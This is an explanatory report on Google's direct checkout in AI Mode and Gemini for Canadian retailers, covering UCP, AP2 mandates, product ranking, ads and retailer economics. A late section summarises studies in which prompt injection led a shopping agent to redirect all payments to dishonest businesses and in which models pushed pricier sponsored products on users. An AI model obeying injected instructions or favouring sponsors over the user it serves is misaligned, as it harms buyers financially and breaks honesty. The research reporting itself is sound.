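Google Pay can send either the customer's saved card number or a substitute number with a one-time code that helps prove the payment is genuine. The documents conflict on whether Google's AI services support both. Checkout.com wrote in September that they supported only the ordinary card number, so retailers could not shift liability for fraud to the card's issuer. Google's help page also mentions only ordinary card numbers, but the examples in Google's October guide list both methods. Google may have been adding the more secure method, or may have copied a standard list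 of options into its examples. Until Google confirms a change, Canadian retailers should assume that they carry the risk of a fraudulent payment.

### Other ways to finish a purchase

Native checkout is one of four arrangements, which differ in whose pages the shopper uses and how much of the work Google's software does.

Embedded checkout puts the retailer's own checkout page in a frame inside Google's service. Google's *Checkout Integration* describes it as an optional addition to native checkout for retailers with complicated products or special branding. A shop that engraves jewellery might need it to let the buyer preview the engraving. The retailer can still leave some tasks to Google, such as choosing a saved address or card. It then hides its own form for that task so the shopper does not see two.

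The shop's page and Google's page have to exchange messages throughout the checkout, so a malicious website could interfere. Google's *Embedded checkout* therefore tells retailers to check the origin of every message and to let only trusted services display the page. Google also releases a payment token only when the shopper takes an action, such as pressing a button, so the shop's page cannot request one by itself. Retailers must remove links that lead out of the checkout, including "Continue Shopping".

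With cart transfer, the shopper pays on the retailer's own site, and Google does not handle the payment. According to Google's *Cart API*, this lets the retailer suggest other products. Anna's cart would probably show 12800 and an estimated total, and the shop would add the tax at its own checkout, as in UCP's example. She could then pay in any way the shop accepts, which might include loyalty points or a gift card. Cart transfer is also easier for retailers to set up, because Google asks them to pass fewer checks than for native checkout and does not require the full set of product data.

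The older "Buy for me" checkout does not need the retailer to build a UCP connection, because Google's software works through the retailer's ordinary checkout pages. A redesign of those pages could disrupt it. Native checkout instead uses a format agreed in advance, which specifies where to put the postal code and where to find the tax.

### Where the AI stops

In native checkout, the AI model's part ends before the payment screen. Google's June guide divides the purchase into four stages. First, the shopper chooses the items, perhaps with an AI agent's help. Second, when she decides to check out, the agent passes the session to a Google screen. Third, she enters her address and payment details and submits the order, all on that screen. Google states that the agent "is not involved in this part". Fourth, Google confirms the order and may return her to the conversation.

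The reason Google gives is determinism, meaning the same input always produces the same result. A language model can word the same answer differently each time and can make mistakes, which is a bigger problem when it fills in an address than when it suggests a sweater. UCP also requires the retailer's software for handling sessions to be deterministic, so a shop could use a language model to write product descriptions but should not let one generate the price during checkout.

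Checkout.com's guide instead describes "Google's AI agent" as creating the session, showing the order summary, sending the payment token and confirming the order. Google's account deserves more weight because Google built the system. Checkout.com was probably using the phrase loosely for all of Google's software, and the retailer's server receives the same messages either way.

The specification lets an AI agent do a little more than Google does. The agent may add items to the session and select the delivery address, but it must then hand over to a fixed, trusted screen where the shopper reviews the details and places the order. She can go back to the agent from there to add something. She must finalise the purchase herself unless the service supports AP2 mandates.

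A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the buyer has authorised. If the retailer and the AI service both support mandates, the retailer first signs the checkout terms, and the AI service must verify that signature before showing the terms to the shopper. Two mandates then record her approval, as AP2 explains. The checkout mandate contains the full terms of the purchase she agreed to, including the retailer's signature, so neither side can later change the price without leaving evidence. The payment mandate records her permission to use a particular card for this purchase and serves as proof for the card's issuer and the payment network. Once the retailer and the AI service have agreed to use mandates, UCP forbids the retailer from completing an order without a checkout mandate.

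Mandates could also let a buyer give permission in advance. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets her limit which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. Anna might authorise an agent to buy that sweater from either of two shops, and leave it to place the order when her size came back into stock. A signature would help settle whether the agent had stayed within her instructions, but would not show that it had chosen well.

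Google's examples of native checkout do not include mandates. They list checkout and delivery as the functions, and the final request carries an ordinary Google Pay token. When Handa and Gupta introduced UCP in January, they wrote that "every authorization is backed by cryptographic proof of user consent". That description fits AP2 better than the checkout in Google's guides, where the main evidence of Anna's consent is that she pressed a button on Google's screen.

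Jean-Philippe Gauthier of Google Canada has been more careful, saying that the agent does not complete the transaction today, which matches the technical documents. The word "agentic" therefore somewhat overstates what direct checkout does. It better describes the earlier stage, when AI Mode searches, compares and shortens a list at the shopper's request. The checkout itself is closer to an ordinary online form with the details already filled in. Google's help page for merchants similarly uses "agentic checkout" for "Buy for me", which Canadians never received, and describes UCP checkout separately.

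Google chose this limit for the current service and designed the system so that the limit can change. In its guide to checkout types, Google writes that it will show the buyer a screen "at launch", but that the same connection "will also enable more agentic experiences in the future". This may be why it requires native checkout even from retailers that would prefer to embed their own page. A person has to operate an embedded page, whereas software could send the messages used to buy Anna's sweater without anyone looking at a screen.

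## How does Google choose which products to show?

Google picks the products it shows in AI Mode and the Gemini app from the Shopping Graph, its database of products and sellers. Jean-Philippe Gauthier of Google Canada has said the selection uses the same algorithm as Google's other results, with purchase history among its signals. Google has not published the algorithm or the weight of each signal, so outsiders can rarely tell why a particular product appears. Retailers can also pay to appear in AI Mode, including in Canada since late October 2026. The Gemini app has no ads so far.

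### The Shopping Graph

The Shopping Graph holds more than 50 billion product listings, and Google updates two billion of them every hour, according to *Shopping made easier with the Gemini app* (2026), Google's March announcement of the app's shopping features in Canada. The number of different products is probably much smaller, because a shoe sold by 200 shops may account for 200 listings.

Google would need 25 hours to update all 50 billion listings once at two billion an hour. It presumably updates some far more often than others, because the price of a television in a holiday sale changes more often than the price of a replacement hinge. The retailer's server supplies the current price once a shopper presses Buy, but an old price can still affect which products she sees. If a jacket dropped from $220 to $190 this morning and Google has not updated the listing, a search for jackets under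 $200 may leave it out.

Google says the database stores availability, shoppers' reviews, pros and cons, materials, colours and sizes as well as prices. It counted 35 billion listings when it wrote that description. PPC Land's *Google launches agentic checkout and AI shopping tools for holiday season* reports that the total rose from 45 billion in October 2024 to more than 50 billion in November 2025, and that the Gemini app draws on the same Shopping Graph data as Search. The shared data fits Gauthier's statement, although two services can use the same database and still rank its contents differently.

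An AI answer also has room for fewer products than a page of search results. Google says the Gemini app shows a carousel of pictures to someone who wants gift ideas, and a comparison table to someone deciding between a few suitcases. If a table holds four products, it leaves out the one ranked tenth, which a shopper could still find on an ordinary results page by scrolling down. A product's rank can therefore matter much more to a retailer in AI Mode than in ordinary Search.

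Gauthier's statement probably also leaves out part of the process. When a woman writes that she runs before dawn and feels the cold, the AI model has to work out that she needs reflective strips and insulation before any algorithm can rank jackets. The model then writes the text that recommends some of them. Google's ordinary product results depend less on these two steps.

Because Google uses purchase history, two people who ask the same question may see different products. Someone who often buys Joe Fresh clothes might see more of them. Gauthier described this only briefly, without specifying which purchases count or whether Google uses only those it handled itself.

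### What retailers tell Google

Retailers supply much of the product data through Merchant Center, and AI shopping gives them a reason to supply more. As Retail TouchPoints' *Exclusive Q&A* (2026) explains, longer searches reveal why people want a product and how they will use it, but this helps only if the product data is detailed enough to match. The listing "women's running jacket, black, medium" is adequate for someone who types "black running jacket", but it gives Google little to work with when someone asks for a jacket to wear on dark, icy mornings.

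In May 2026 Google opened "conversational attributes" to retailers worldwide. These are extra fields for describing products in the terms people use when they talk to an AI model. The newsletter *Google quietly added a new set of Merchant Center attributes* lists several, including common questions with their answers, links to manuals, related accessories, and a popularity rank. All are optional, and leaving them out does not affect whether Google approves a product.

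Retailers report the popularity rank themselves. It compares a product with the rest of the same shop's catalogue, which limits how much a shop can exaggerate, because moving one sweater up means moving another down. It is unclear how much weight Google gives the rank.

Errors in product data may matter as much as missing data. Google has long compared the data retailers send with what their websites show. Aleyda Solis' *What UCP Means for Ecommerce SEO* argues that UCP makes a mismatch riskier because it can block a purchase through an AI agent. This is a search consultant's judgement, but it is plausible because the shop's server can refuse to start a checkout for a sold-out product.

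Google has also promised retailers a Merchant Center tool that compares a brand's share of voice in Google's AI services with that of similar brands. Share of voice is roughly how much of the available exposure a brand gets. In May, Google said it would release the tool in Canada and four other countries "in the coming months". The tool could show a retailer that its competitors appear more often, but the retailer would still have to guess why.

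### Does offering direct checkout improve a product's placement?

It is unclear whether native_commerce, the setting a product needs for a Buy button, affects the product's ranking. Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* describes the setting as a condition for the button and does not say that it helps or hurts ranking. Gauthier's statement about a common algorithm suggests that the setting has no special effect, since most of Google's results have nothing to do with direct checkout. But he did not list all the algorithm's signals, and the setting could be one of them.

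Commentators disagree about whether offering direct checkout affects a product's visibility. Clear Ads, an advertising agency, says native_commerce "is not a ranking signal" and has no effect on how often AI Mode recommends a product. It describes the setting as a gate that is either open or closed. *Google Announces AI Mode Checkout Protocol, Business Agent*, published by Search Engine Journal in January before anyone could buy this way, suggested that products from retailers who stay out might become harder to find once shoppers expect to finish their purchases on Google. Neither view is based on a published test.

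Both could be partly right, because checkout could help a product without being a signal itself. If Google's algorithm favours products that people click on and buy, as many shopping algorithms do, and the Buy button makes people more likely to buy, products with the button will gradually rise in the results. Purchase history could have a similar effect. When a shopper buys a jacket from lululemon through Google, Google knows about it, but it may not know about a jacket she bought on another shop's website. Google could then show her more lululemon products in her next search.

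Retailers also have reason to be suspicious of how Google ranks products, since Google wants people to use its checkout. The European Commission has fined Google for favouring its own services, which supports that suspicion but isn't evidence about how AI Mode ranks products in Canada.

A retailer with 200 similar products could test this fairly easily by turning native_commerce on for a random half of them and counting how often each half appeared in answers to the same questions over a few weeks. If the two groups had equally good data and prices, a large difference would suggest that the setting, or the behaviour it causes, affected which products were shown. Counting how often lululemon appears would be much less informative, because a popular brand would appear often in answers about running jackets anyway.

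### Sponsored listings in AI Mode

On 28 October 2026, one week before it launched direct checkout in Canada, Google announced that it was bringing ads in AI Mode to Canada and nine other countries. Canadians who started using AI Mode for holiday shopping therefore got the ads and the Buy button at almost the same time. The ads in the new countries are in English, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), so people who use AI Mode in French may not see them yet.

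Sponsored products appear alongside the ones the AI model recommends. For example, someone looking for a phone with a good camera and long battery life might see paid listings for matching phones next to the usual recommendations (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google promises to label the paid listings "Sponsored".

Ads from a retailer's existing Google Search and Shopping campaigns can run automatically in AI Mode, and the retailer cannot switch off that placement alone, according to *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode ads* (Rijo, 2026). A sponsored listing in AI Mode therefore does not need to come from a shop that offers direct checkout. For example, a small shoe shop in Halifax that cannot yet get a Buy button could still have a paid listing.

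Some products may be harder to advertise in AI Mode. In December 2025, Google began showing ads in Canada in AI Overviews, the AI summaries above ordinary search results, but excluded sensitive categories such as alcohol, finance and healthcare. If similar exclusions apply in AI Mode, Shoppers Drug Mart could probably advertise lipstick there but perhaps not cold remedies.

Google says its research shows that people are comfortable with the ads. Its main evidence is that people click on sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode at similar rates. This may be because the sponsored products are about as relevant as the others, or because many people do not notice the label. Google's announcement includes no figures that would help distinguish between these explanations.

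The labels have not always been clear, at least in tests. In late October, Google appeared to be testing a layout that mixed paid and unpaid products under a label that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". In *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, the search journalist Barry Schwartz (2026) wrote that he could not tell, even from screenshots, whether the items under "All products" were ads. It is unclear whether any Canadians saw this layout or whether Google kept it.

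Ads have also become more prominent in AI Mode over the past few months. In August, *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was placing carousels of shopping ads in the middle of answers and a similar unit at the bottom. *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that by early November a single answer could contain four ads, though Schwartz was not sure the change was new. Google has also officially shown four ads above ordinary search results since 2016, but four ads take up a larger share of an answer that recommends five products than of a page with dozens of links.

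In the United States, Google also launched ads on follow-up questions in October. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation on 6 November in which carousels of sponsored phones and phone cases followed two of the turns. Google has not announced this for Canada. If it arrives, it will matter particularly for shopping, because people use follow-up questions to narrow down their choice. A person who asks for laptops and then for laptops under $1,000 is much closer to buying the second time.

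Google may also use more personal information to choose the ads. In October it changed its privacy policy so that information from a person's Gmail, Google Photos and Google Drive can influence the ads they see in AI Mode if they have connected those services (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). An emailed receipt for running shoes might lead to an ad for running socks. It is unclear how many Canadians can connect these services or have done so.

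### Direct Offers

Direct Offers is a Google advertising programme that lets retailers show a special discount to people shopping in AI Mode. Google announced it as a pilot in January 2026. The first participants included the luggage brand Samsonite, the pet supplies chain Petco and some Shopify merchants. In Google's example, a person searches for a rug and a relevant retailer offers her 20% off. The retailer sets up the offer in its advertising campaign, and Google decides when to show it.

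Google first tested the offers as ads beside the conversation, but in May it said that they would "naturally surface in the AI Mode response" as people explored their options. This makes the offers easier to find, but it also puts paid promotions closer to the AI model's own advice, so shoppers depend more on the label to tell the two apart.

Google said the same month that retailers using UCP would soon be able to add checkout to Direct Offers and to shopping ads on YouTube. This is the clearest connection Google has made between checkout and advertising, and it could affect placement by changing how much retailers are willing to pay for ads. Suppose a shop earns $30 on each jacket. If two in every 100 people who click on its ad buy one, a click is worth 60 cents to the shop. If a Buy button raised that to three in 100, a click would be worth 90 cents, and the shop could bid more than a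 competitor without the button. Its ad would then appear more often even if Google's unpaid ranking ignored checkout.

It is unclear whether Direct Offers has reached Canada. Google did not include it in the terms of the Canadian checkout launch, and its October announcement about ads in AI Mode concerned sponsored listings. Until Google names a Canadian participant, a discount shown in an AI Mode answer in Canada is more likely to be an ordinary sale price from the retailer's product data than a Direct Offer.

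### Ads in the Gemini app

Google introduced shopping results in the Gemini app without ads in late 2025, and the app still had none in early December 2026. A Canadian shopping for a jacket in the app therefore sees only unpaid listings, while someone searching for one in AI Mode may also see sponsored listings.

Google's position on ads in the Gemini app has shifted. In December 2025, the trade magazine Adweek reported that Google had begun telling advertisers about possible ads in Gemini in 2026, and Google rejected the report, according to ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025). Its head of ads said there were no current plans for them. By April 2026, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to the idea and suggested that ad formats could move to the app if they worked in AI Mode.

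The strongest sign so far is a job advertisement from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports on the listing, drawing on an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The director's team would develop models that combine clues from several messages to recognise when a person may want to buy something, and then match that person with advertisers' offers. Paid content would have to be clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company replaced "Ads" in the job title with "Monetization" but left the description unchanged.

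A job advertisement is good evidence that Google wants to build something, but it gives little indication of when it will launch. Google has not said where the ads would appear, whether paying subscribers would see them, or which countries would get them first. Canada was in the second group of countries to get ads in AI Mode, so the United States may well be first again.

### How AI models choose when researchers test them

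Researchers cannot see how Google ranks products, but they can test how AI models choose products in an artificial shop. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave models from several companies a mock shopping page and asked them to choose a product. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so any consistent difference in the choices had to come from those changes.

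A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. All the models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns, so no single position was best for sellers. The models were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" tag and more likely to choose one that the shop itself had endorsed. They also tended to choose products with lower prices and better ratings, much as people do, but how strongly they did so varied widely from model to model.

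The researchers also had a second AI model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the first. Small changes in wording could substantially increase a seller's share of purchases. This is probably the result that matters most to Canadian retailers, because Google is now inviting them to write more text for its AI services. A shop might gain customers from a competitor with an equally good sweater by describing its own in a way that appeals more to an AI model.

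*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examined a market of AI agents. Customers' agents exchanged messages with the agents of competing businesses, such as restaurants, and then placed orders. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. The agents' choices also got worse as the number of options increased.

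Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the customers' agents, for instance with invented credentials or with instructions hidden in their messages (prompt injection). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to strong prompt injection. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o, prompt injection redirected all payments to the dishonest businesses. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the exact results are weak evidence about the models Google uses today, but the differences between them suggest that shopping behaviour can change whenever Google updates the model behind AI Mode.

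Neither experiment gave the AI models a reason to favour anyone but the buyer. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tests what models do when the company running a chatbot would profit from a particular answer. Most of the models favoured the company over the user in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. When the user was already trying to buy something else, GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options in 94% of cases.

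The models were doing different jobs, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that models avoid products with a "sponsored" tag. A model that shops for a buyer can treat the tag as a warning, while a model that works for a company with sponsors may treat sponsorship as part of its instructions. AI Mode is closer to the second case because Google both runs the model and sells the ads. However, Google describes its ads as separate, labelled listings, and there is no public evidence that it tells the model to recommend advertisers in the text it writes.

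### What changes when a person makes the choice

In Google's checkout, the shopper picks the product and confirms the order, which removes some of the problems in these experiments. An AI model misled by a dishonest description can't spend the shopper's money by itself. The shopper can notice that a jacket is too expensive, or that a supposedly waterproof one has poor reviews from people who wore it in the rain.

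The preference for the first proposal probably doesn't apply directly to Google, either. In Microsoft's market, businesses competed to answer the customer's agent. Google chooses from product data it already has, so how quickly a shop answers checkout requests should not affect whether its products appear.

The effects of position and description are harder to escape, because they can influence the shortlist. Suppose 40 jackets fit a request and the AI model presents four. Comparing those four carefully helps the shopper avoid a bad one, but she may never learn that a jacket left off the list was warmer and $30 cheaper. She can reduce the problem by asking for more options or checking an ordinary search page, although this takes some of the time AI Mode was supposed to save.

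People may also be worse at spotting advertising in a conversation than on a page of links. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 179 participants use a chatbot with no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads woven into its answers. Participants had trouble detecting the ads, and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy. Google's sponsored listings should be easier to recognise because they are separate, labelled items. The experiment is more relevant to formats that appear within the answer, such as Direct Offers, and to whatever ads Google eventually builds for the Gemini app.

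## What do retailers and Google each get from it?

Retailers hope direct checkout will bring new customers and fewer abandoned purchases, but they lose the shopper's visit to their website. They still set their prices, manage their stock, handle returns and receive a record of each order. Google has not announced a commission on these sales. It makes most of its money from advertising, and it can sell more ads if people shop in AI Mode.

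### What retailers hope to gain

Google's main argument to retailers is that direct checkout could reduce abandoned carts. Many online shoppers fill a cart and leave without paying, and Google says this happens more when they have to switch between tabs, apps and stores, according to Quintet. Direct checkout removes some of the steps where people give up, such as finding the product again on the retailer's website or typing an address on a phone. But it doesn't help when people leave because delivery costs too much or because they only wanted to see the total. On its help page for merchants, Google says only that the feature "may help to boost confidence and reduce basket abandonment".

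Retailers also hope to reach people who would not otherwise have bought from them. After Alphabet, Google's parent company, released its second-quarter results, PPC Land reported that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users worldwide. But a retailer's products can appear in AI Mode without direct checkout, so the Buy button adds customers only if it attracts buyers who would not have followed a link. This might happen with less familiar shops. Someone in Saskatoon who has never used Simons' website may be more willing to buy a sweater from Simons if she doesn't have to open an account first.

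### How much control retailers keep

Jean-Philippe Gauthier of Google Canada says retailers have complete control over their inventory and prices. Retailers do set both, but they don't have complete control over how shoppers see them.

According to Google's Q&A about UCP, the retailer has to check its own stock during checkout. If a sweater sells out while Anna is ordering it, the shop's server reports this and Google shows her a message, such as a suggestion to "try another option or check back later". The shop could offer her the same sweater in navy on its own website, but in AI Mode the next option may be a competitor's.

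The retailer's server also sets the price, and Google may not replace the total. But Search Engine Journal points out that Google has long enforced Merchant Center rules meant to stop shops from charging more at checkout than the listed price. A shop can raise its price, but it has to update its listing too. It also cannot choose which competitors' prices appear beside its own.

Retailers have more say over which products they sell this way, because each product needs its own setting to get a Buy button. A pharmacy chain could use Google to sell a moisturiser that customers reorder every two months, and keep gift sets for its own website, where it can present them properly.

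Google tells merchants in its introduction to UCP that they will "keep all of your customer data and relationships". The shop gets the buyer's name, contact details and order, and Google labels its requests so that the shop can separate these orders from its website sales. But Google also keeps the information on the buyer's "My orders" page indefinitely unless the buyer asks Google to delete it. The shop therefore shares these records with a company that sells advertising to its competitors.

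The shop may also find it harder to market to buyers after the sale. Many shops have a tick box at their own checkout for agreeing to marketing emails, but in September Google was still planning a way to offer this in its checkout. This matters less in Canada, where the anti-spam law generally lets a business email customers for two years after a purchase, provided they can unsubscribe.

### What a retailer loses with the website visit

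Retailers can learn from website visits even when nobody buys. If 500 people look at a green sweater, open the size chart and leave, the retailer may suspect that the sizing is confusing. With direct checkout, Google contacts the retailer's server only once a shopper presses Buy. The retailer can see that someone gave up at the delivery charge, but not that hundreds of others asked AI Mode about the sweater and chose something else.

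The visit also leads to add-on sales. Search Engine Journal's *Google's UCP Checkout Brings New Tradeoffs For Retailers*, written soon after Google introduced UCP in January, gives the example of a camera shop whose website suggests lenses, memory cards and cases. The article was prompted by an email from a retailer worried about losing this kind of contact with customers. It also describes a shop that spends $30 on Google ads to win a customer who buys a $50 product. If the product costs the shop $25, the shop loses $5 on the order and has to make it back through add-ons or later purchases.

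Pichai described a partial remedy when he introduced UCP, saying that a luggage brand could suggest packing cubes at checkout and make special offers to returning customers based on their past purchases. Quintet's account of the Canadian terms doesn't mention such suggestions.

Some retailers also earn money from advertising on their own sites. A sunscreen brand might pay a pharmacy chain to appear at the top of the chain's skincare page, and the space is worth less if fewer people visit. The brand could move that money to Google. IGD, a British research organisation for the grocery trade, expects retailers' advertising businesses to move into conversations with AI. It points to Amazon, whose shopping assistant Rufus already includes sponsored prompts. Amazon can include them because it owns Rufus, but a shop selling through AI Mode doesn't own the assistant.

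Finally, the retailer gives up most of its control over how the checkout looks. In native checkout the shopper sees Google's screens, even though Google offers merchants "full control" of their brand. Embedded checkout, which shows the retailer's own page inside Google's service, is only for "specific, approved merchants". Losing control of the design probably matters more to lululemon, which spends heavily on its brand's image, than to a Shopify merchant selling phone chargers.

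Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many of the sales are new. Suppose a shop earns $30 on each jacket, plus an average of $10 from add-ons, advertising and later orders when the customer buys on its website. A website sale is then worth $40 and a sale through Google $30, so the shop needs four sales through Google to replace three on its website. It gains $30 from a customer who would never have bought from it otherwise, but loses $10 when a regular customer pays on Google instead.

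### Why loyalty matters to Loblaw

Loblaw has more to lose than most retailers because its loyalty programme, PC Optimum, covers both Shoppers Drug Mart and its supermarkets. A customer can collect points on shampoo at the pharmacy and spend them on groceries, which gives her a reason to keep using both. Loblaw can also use the programme to see what the same person buys in each place and choose offers for her.

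In an article about Canadian grocers, the consultancy EY argues that selling through AI agents depends on good data, particularly from loyalty programmes. Loblaw would get less of that data from a Google sale that isn't linked to a PC Optimum account. It could try to match the order to an account by email address, but the buyer may use a different address with Google.

Google plans to address this with identity linking, which would let customers get their loyalty benefits when they buy on Google. Pichai said in January that UCP would also let shoppers join a loyalty programme while buying. If Google and Loblaw connect PC Optimum, customers will have less reason to avoid direct checkout, but also less reason to visit the websites and apps where Loblaw shows its own offers.

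### What the retailers have said about their reasons

Loblaw has given the fullest explanation, though it said little about money. Lauren Steinberg, its chief digital officer, called agentic commerce "a natural evolution of how our customers want to shop", and said Loblaw was making shopping simpler and more personal. Retail Insider argues that Loblaw, already the country's largest retailer with more than 2,800 locations, is trying to gain market share by being present in the AI services where people plan their shopping.

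One Canadian launch partner, quoted by Toneguzzi, gives a reason close to Steinberg's. It says people increasingly discover products through conversational AI, and "our job is to evolve with our customers". The specific reasons of lululemon and Simons are less clear, and the explanations here are guesses. Lululemon may want shoppers to be able to buy from it when they ask AI Mode for running clothes without naming a brand. Simons has far fewer stores than Loblaw and may want to reach customers who don't live near one.

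Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, has been more enthusiastic. In March he told an audience in Los Angeles that AI agents would become personal shoppers and a new way for customers to find merchants, though the initial rollout would take time. He also called agentic shopping "fundamentally merit-based", according to PYMNTS's *Shopify President Says Agents Will Act as Personal Shoppers*. Small brands that use Shopify's software would benefit if an AI model recommended the best running shoe regardless of who made it. His description is optimistic, because a product's position and wording affected AI models' choices in experiments, and Google sells sponsored listings in AI Mode.

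Shopify benefits no matter which of its merchants makes the sale. It also offers a plan for brands whose online shops run on other software, so it can gain business from retailers that don't want to build a connection themselves.

### How a retailer gets in

A retailer that builds its own connection needs programmers, a payment provider that can process Google Pay's encrypted card details, and Google's approval. It must also complete its product data, return policy and contact information in Merchant Center. Its website does not have to accept Google Pay.

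Some of the technical work is easy to overlook. Google lets shoppers enter foreign addresses, so a shop that delivers only in Canada has to reject those addresses itself. Google also can't guarantee which country its requests will come from, so a shop whose security system blocks foreign traffic has to recognise Google's requests without relying on their location.

The work continues after launch. Google recommends that retailers moving to a newer version of UCP run the new connection alongside the old one. Google can then move shoppers across gradually, and move them back if something breaks. A national chain can assign this work to its existing staff, but an independent shoe shop would probably have to hire someone.

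Google still chooses which retailers get in, and has described the steps in two different orders. Its merchant help page, which covers Canada, puts the interest form before the technical work, while its instructions for joining through Merchant Center put the technical work first. If the technical work comes first, a small company could pay for months of programming and still not be selected. Google has not said how many merchants it has accepted through the American version of the tool, according to Rijo.

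Selected retailers get a testing environment where they can try the connection without taking real orders. Merchant Center also alerts them to problems with their product data, returns information or account settings. Canadian retailers are due to get this tool, which Google calls the UCP integration hub, in 2027, later than Google first suggested. The hub should let them choose native checkout, cart transfer, identity linking or a combination of these. Cart transfer may suit smaller shops best because it is easier to set up than native checkout.

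Shopify merchants have much less to do. Shopify runs the technical connection, and its merchants can manage sales in AI Mode, the Gemini app and Microsoft's Copilot from a single Shopify account, according to EY. They still have to keep their prices, photographs and descriptions accurate. In Canada, using Shopify does not guarantee a Buy button, because the launch includes only "select" merchants. Google tells retailers on other shop platforms to ask their provider about its plans.

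### Whether Google charges a commission

It is unclear whether Google takes a share of each sale. In January, Search Engine Journal noted that Google had given no details of fees. Google's later Q&A for retailers covers payments, customer data and legal terms, but does not mention a commission.

Google probably does not charge retailers a standard commission at present. Its instructions do not mention one, and Google would have little reason to leave it out, since retailers would need to know about it before deciding whether to join. Google had also dropped commissions on its earlier Buy on Google service. However, its contracts with large retailers are private and may include other payments. Retailers still pay their payment providers to process cards, as they do for orders on their own websites.

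A commission might bring in less than advertising. In the earlier example, the shop paid Google $30 for ads to sell a $50 product, while a 5% commission on that sale would be $2.50. If a commission discouraged retailers from offering checkout and shoppers went elsewhere, Google could lose more in advertising than it gained in fees.

### How Google earns from shopping

Most of the money Google makes from shopping comes from ads it sells to retailers and brands. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Search and related advertising brought in US$60.4 billion, about 55% of Alphabet's total revenue. This was up 19% from a year earlier, and retail and financial services drove the growth, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). In the second quarter, the figure rose to US$63.3 billion, up 17% from a year earlier, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

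Direct checkout can't have contributed much to the first-quarter growth, because Google only began offering it in February, with two American retailers. Alphabet's results show how valuable shopping ads are to Google but not what the Buy button adds, since the company doesn't separately report revenue from checkout or how much of its search advertising comes from retailers.

Google's executives expect AI to create more places for ads. On the first-quarter call, an analyst said Google had historically shown ads on about 20% of searches. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, replied that that share could rise because Gemini helps Google understand long, complicated searches that used to be hard to earn money from. A request for a jacket for running before dawn in Calgary is that kind of search. Google was also testing an AI Mode ad for retailers that sell the products the AI model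 recommends. A Buy button could make retailers willing to pay more for such an ad.

Checkout may also help Google sell its other services. Schindler said that Target, Wayfair and the British home improvement company Kingfisher had signed large, multi-year deals for cloud computing and advertising, and he mentioned their use of UCP along with the deals. Loblaw similarly announced checkout together with greater use of Google's AI platform.

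Google also has a defensive reason to offer checkout. If people get used to buying through ChatGPT, they may stop using Google for the searches that retailers pay most to advertise on. Google started with some advantages over OpenAI. The Information pointed out in January that Google already had extensive product data and relationships with retailers from its advertising business, and that many shoppers had Google Pay accounts. OpenAI lacked such data, which had slowed its efforts to connect merchants to its checkout.

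### Whether retailers can afford to stay out

Some commentators worry that retailers will have to join even if they dislike the terms. If shoppers get used to paying inside AI Mode, a shop without a Buy button may lose sales to one that has it. As more shops join, shoppers use the service more, and the shops that stay out lose more sales. Once a retailer gets a large share of its orders this way, Google could introduce a commission or change the rules, and the retailer would find it hard to leave.

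Search Engine Journal compares this with selling on Amazon, where merchants reach a huge number of customers but accept less control over their relationship with them. PYMNTS's *Google Aims at Merchants With Open-Source Universal Agentic Protocol* says that moving payment into Google's services changes who controls the customer's path to a purchase.

The jacket example shows how joining could make sense for each shop and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose two competing shops each sell 100 jackets a week on their own websites, where each sale is worth $40 to the shop. If a shop joins, 40 of its customers switch to buying through Google, where each sale is worth $30. A shop that joins alone also takes 20 customers from its competitor.

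| Weekly earnings | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither shop joins | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Only A joins | $4,200 | $3,200 |
| Both join | $3,600 | $3,600 |

Each shop earns more by joining, whatever the other does, but when both join, each ends up $400 a week below where it started. The example assumes that direct checkout only moves sales around. If it also brought each shop 14 extra sales a week, at $30 each, both would be slightly better off than before. It therefore matters a great deal whether Google is right about abandoned carts, which depends on how people behave when they can buy this way.

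Google replies that the standard is open and that shoppers can still use the retailer's site. But an open standard does little to help retailers reach Google's own users because, as Forkast observes, retailers still have to go through Merchant Center to get a Buy button in AI Mode.

Shoppers can pay on the retailer's site, but that option may be less prominent than Google's checkout. The shopping cart Google launched in the United States lets people pay with Google Pay or transfer their items to the merchant's site. Rijo describes a preview image on Google's help page that shows a "Buy now" button above the one for the retailer's own checkout, and many people will press the first button they see. Canadians can still follow an ordinary link to the shop.

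Google also says in its questions and answers that choosing native checkout "does not influence how we rank your offers in product listings". It does not say whether extra clicks and purchases could help a product later. If Google keeps to this policy, a shop that stays out should remain visible and lose only the customers who care about paying on the spot.

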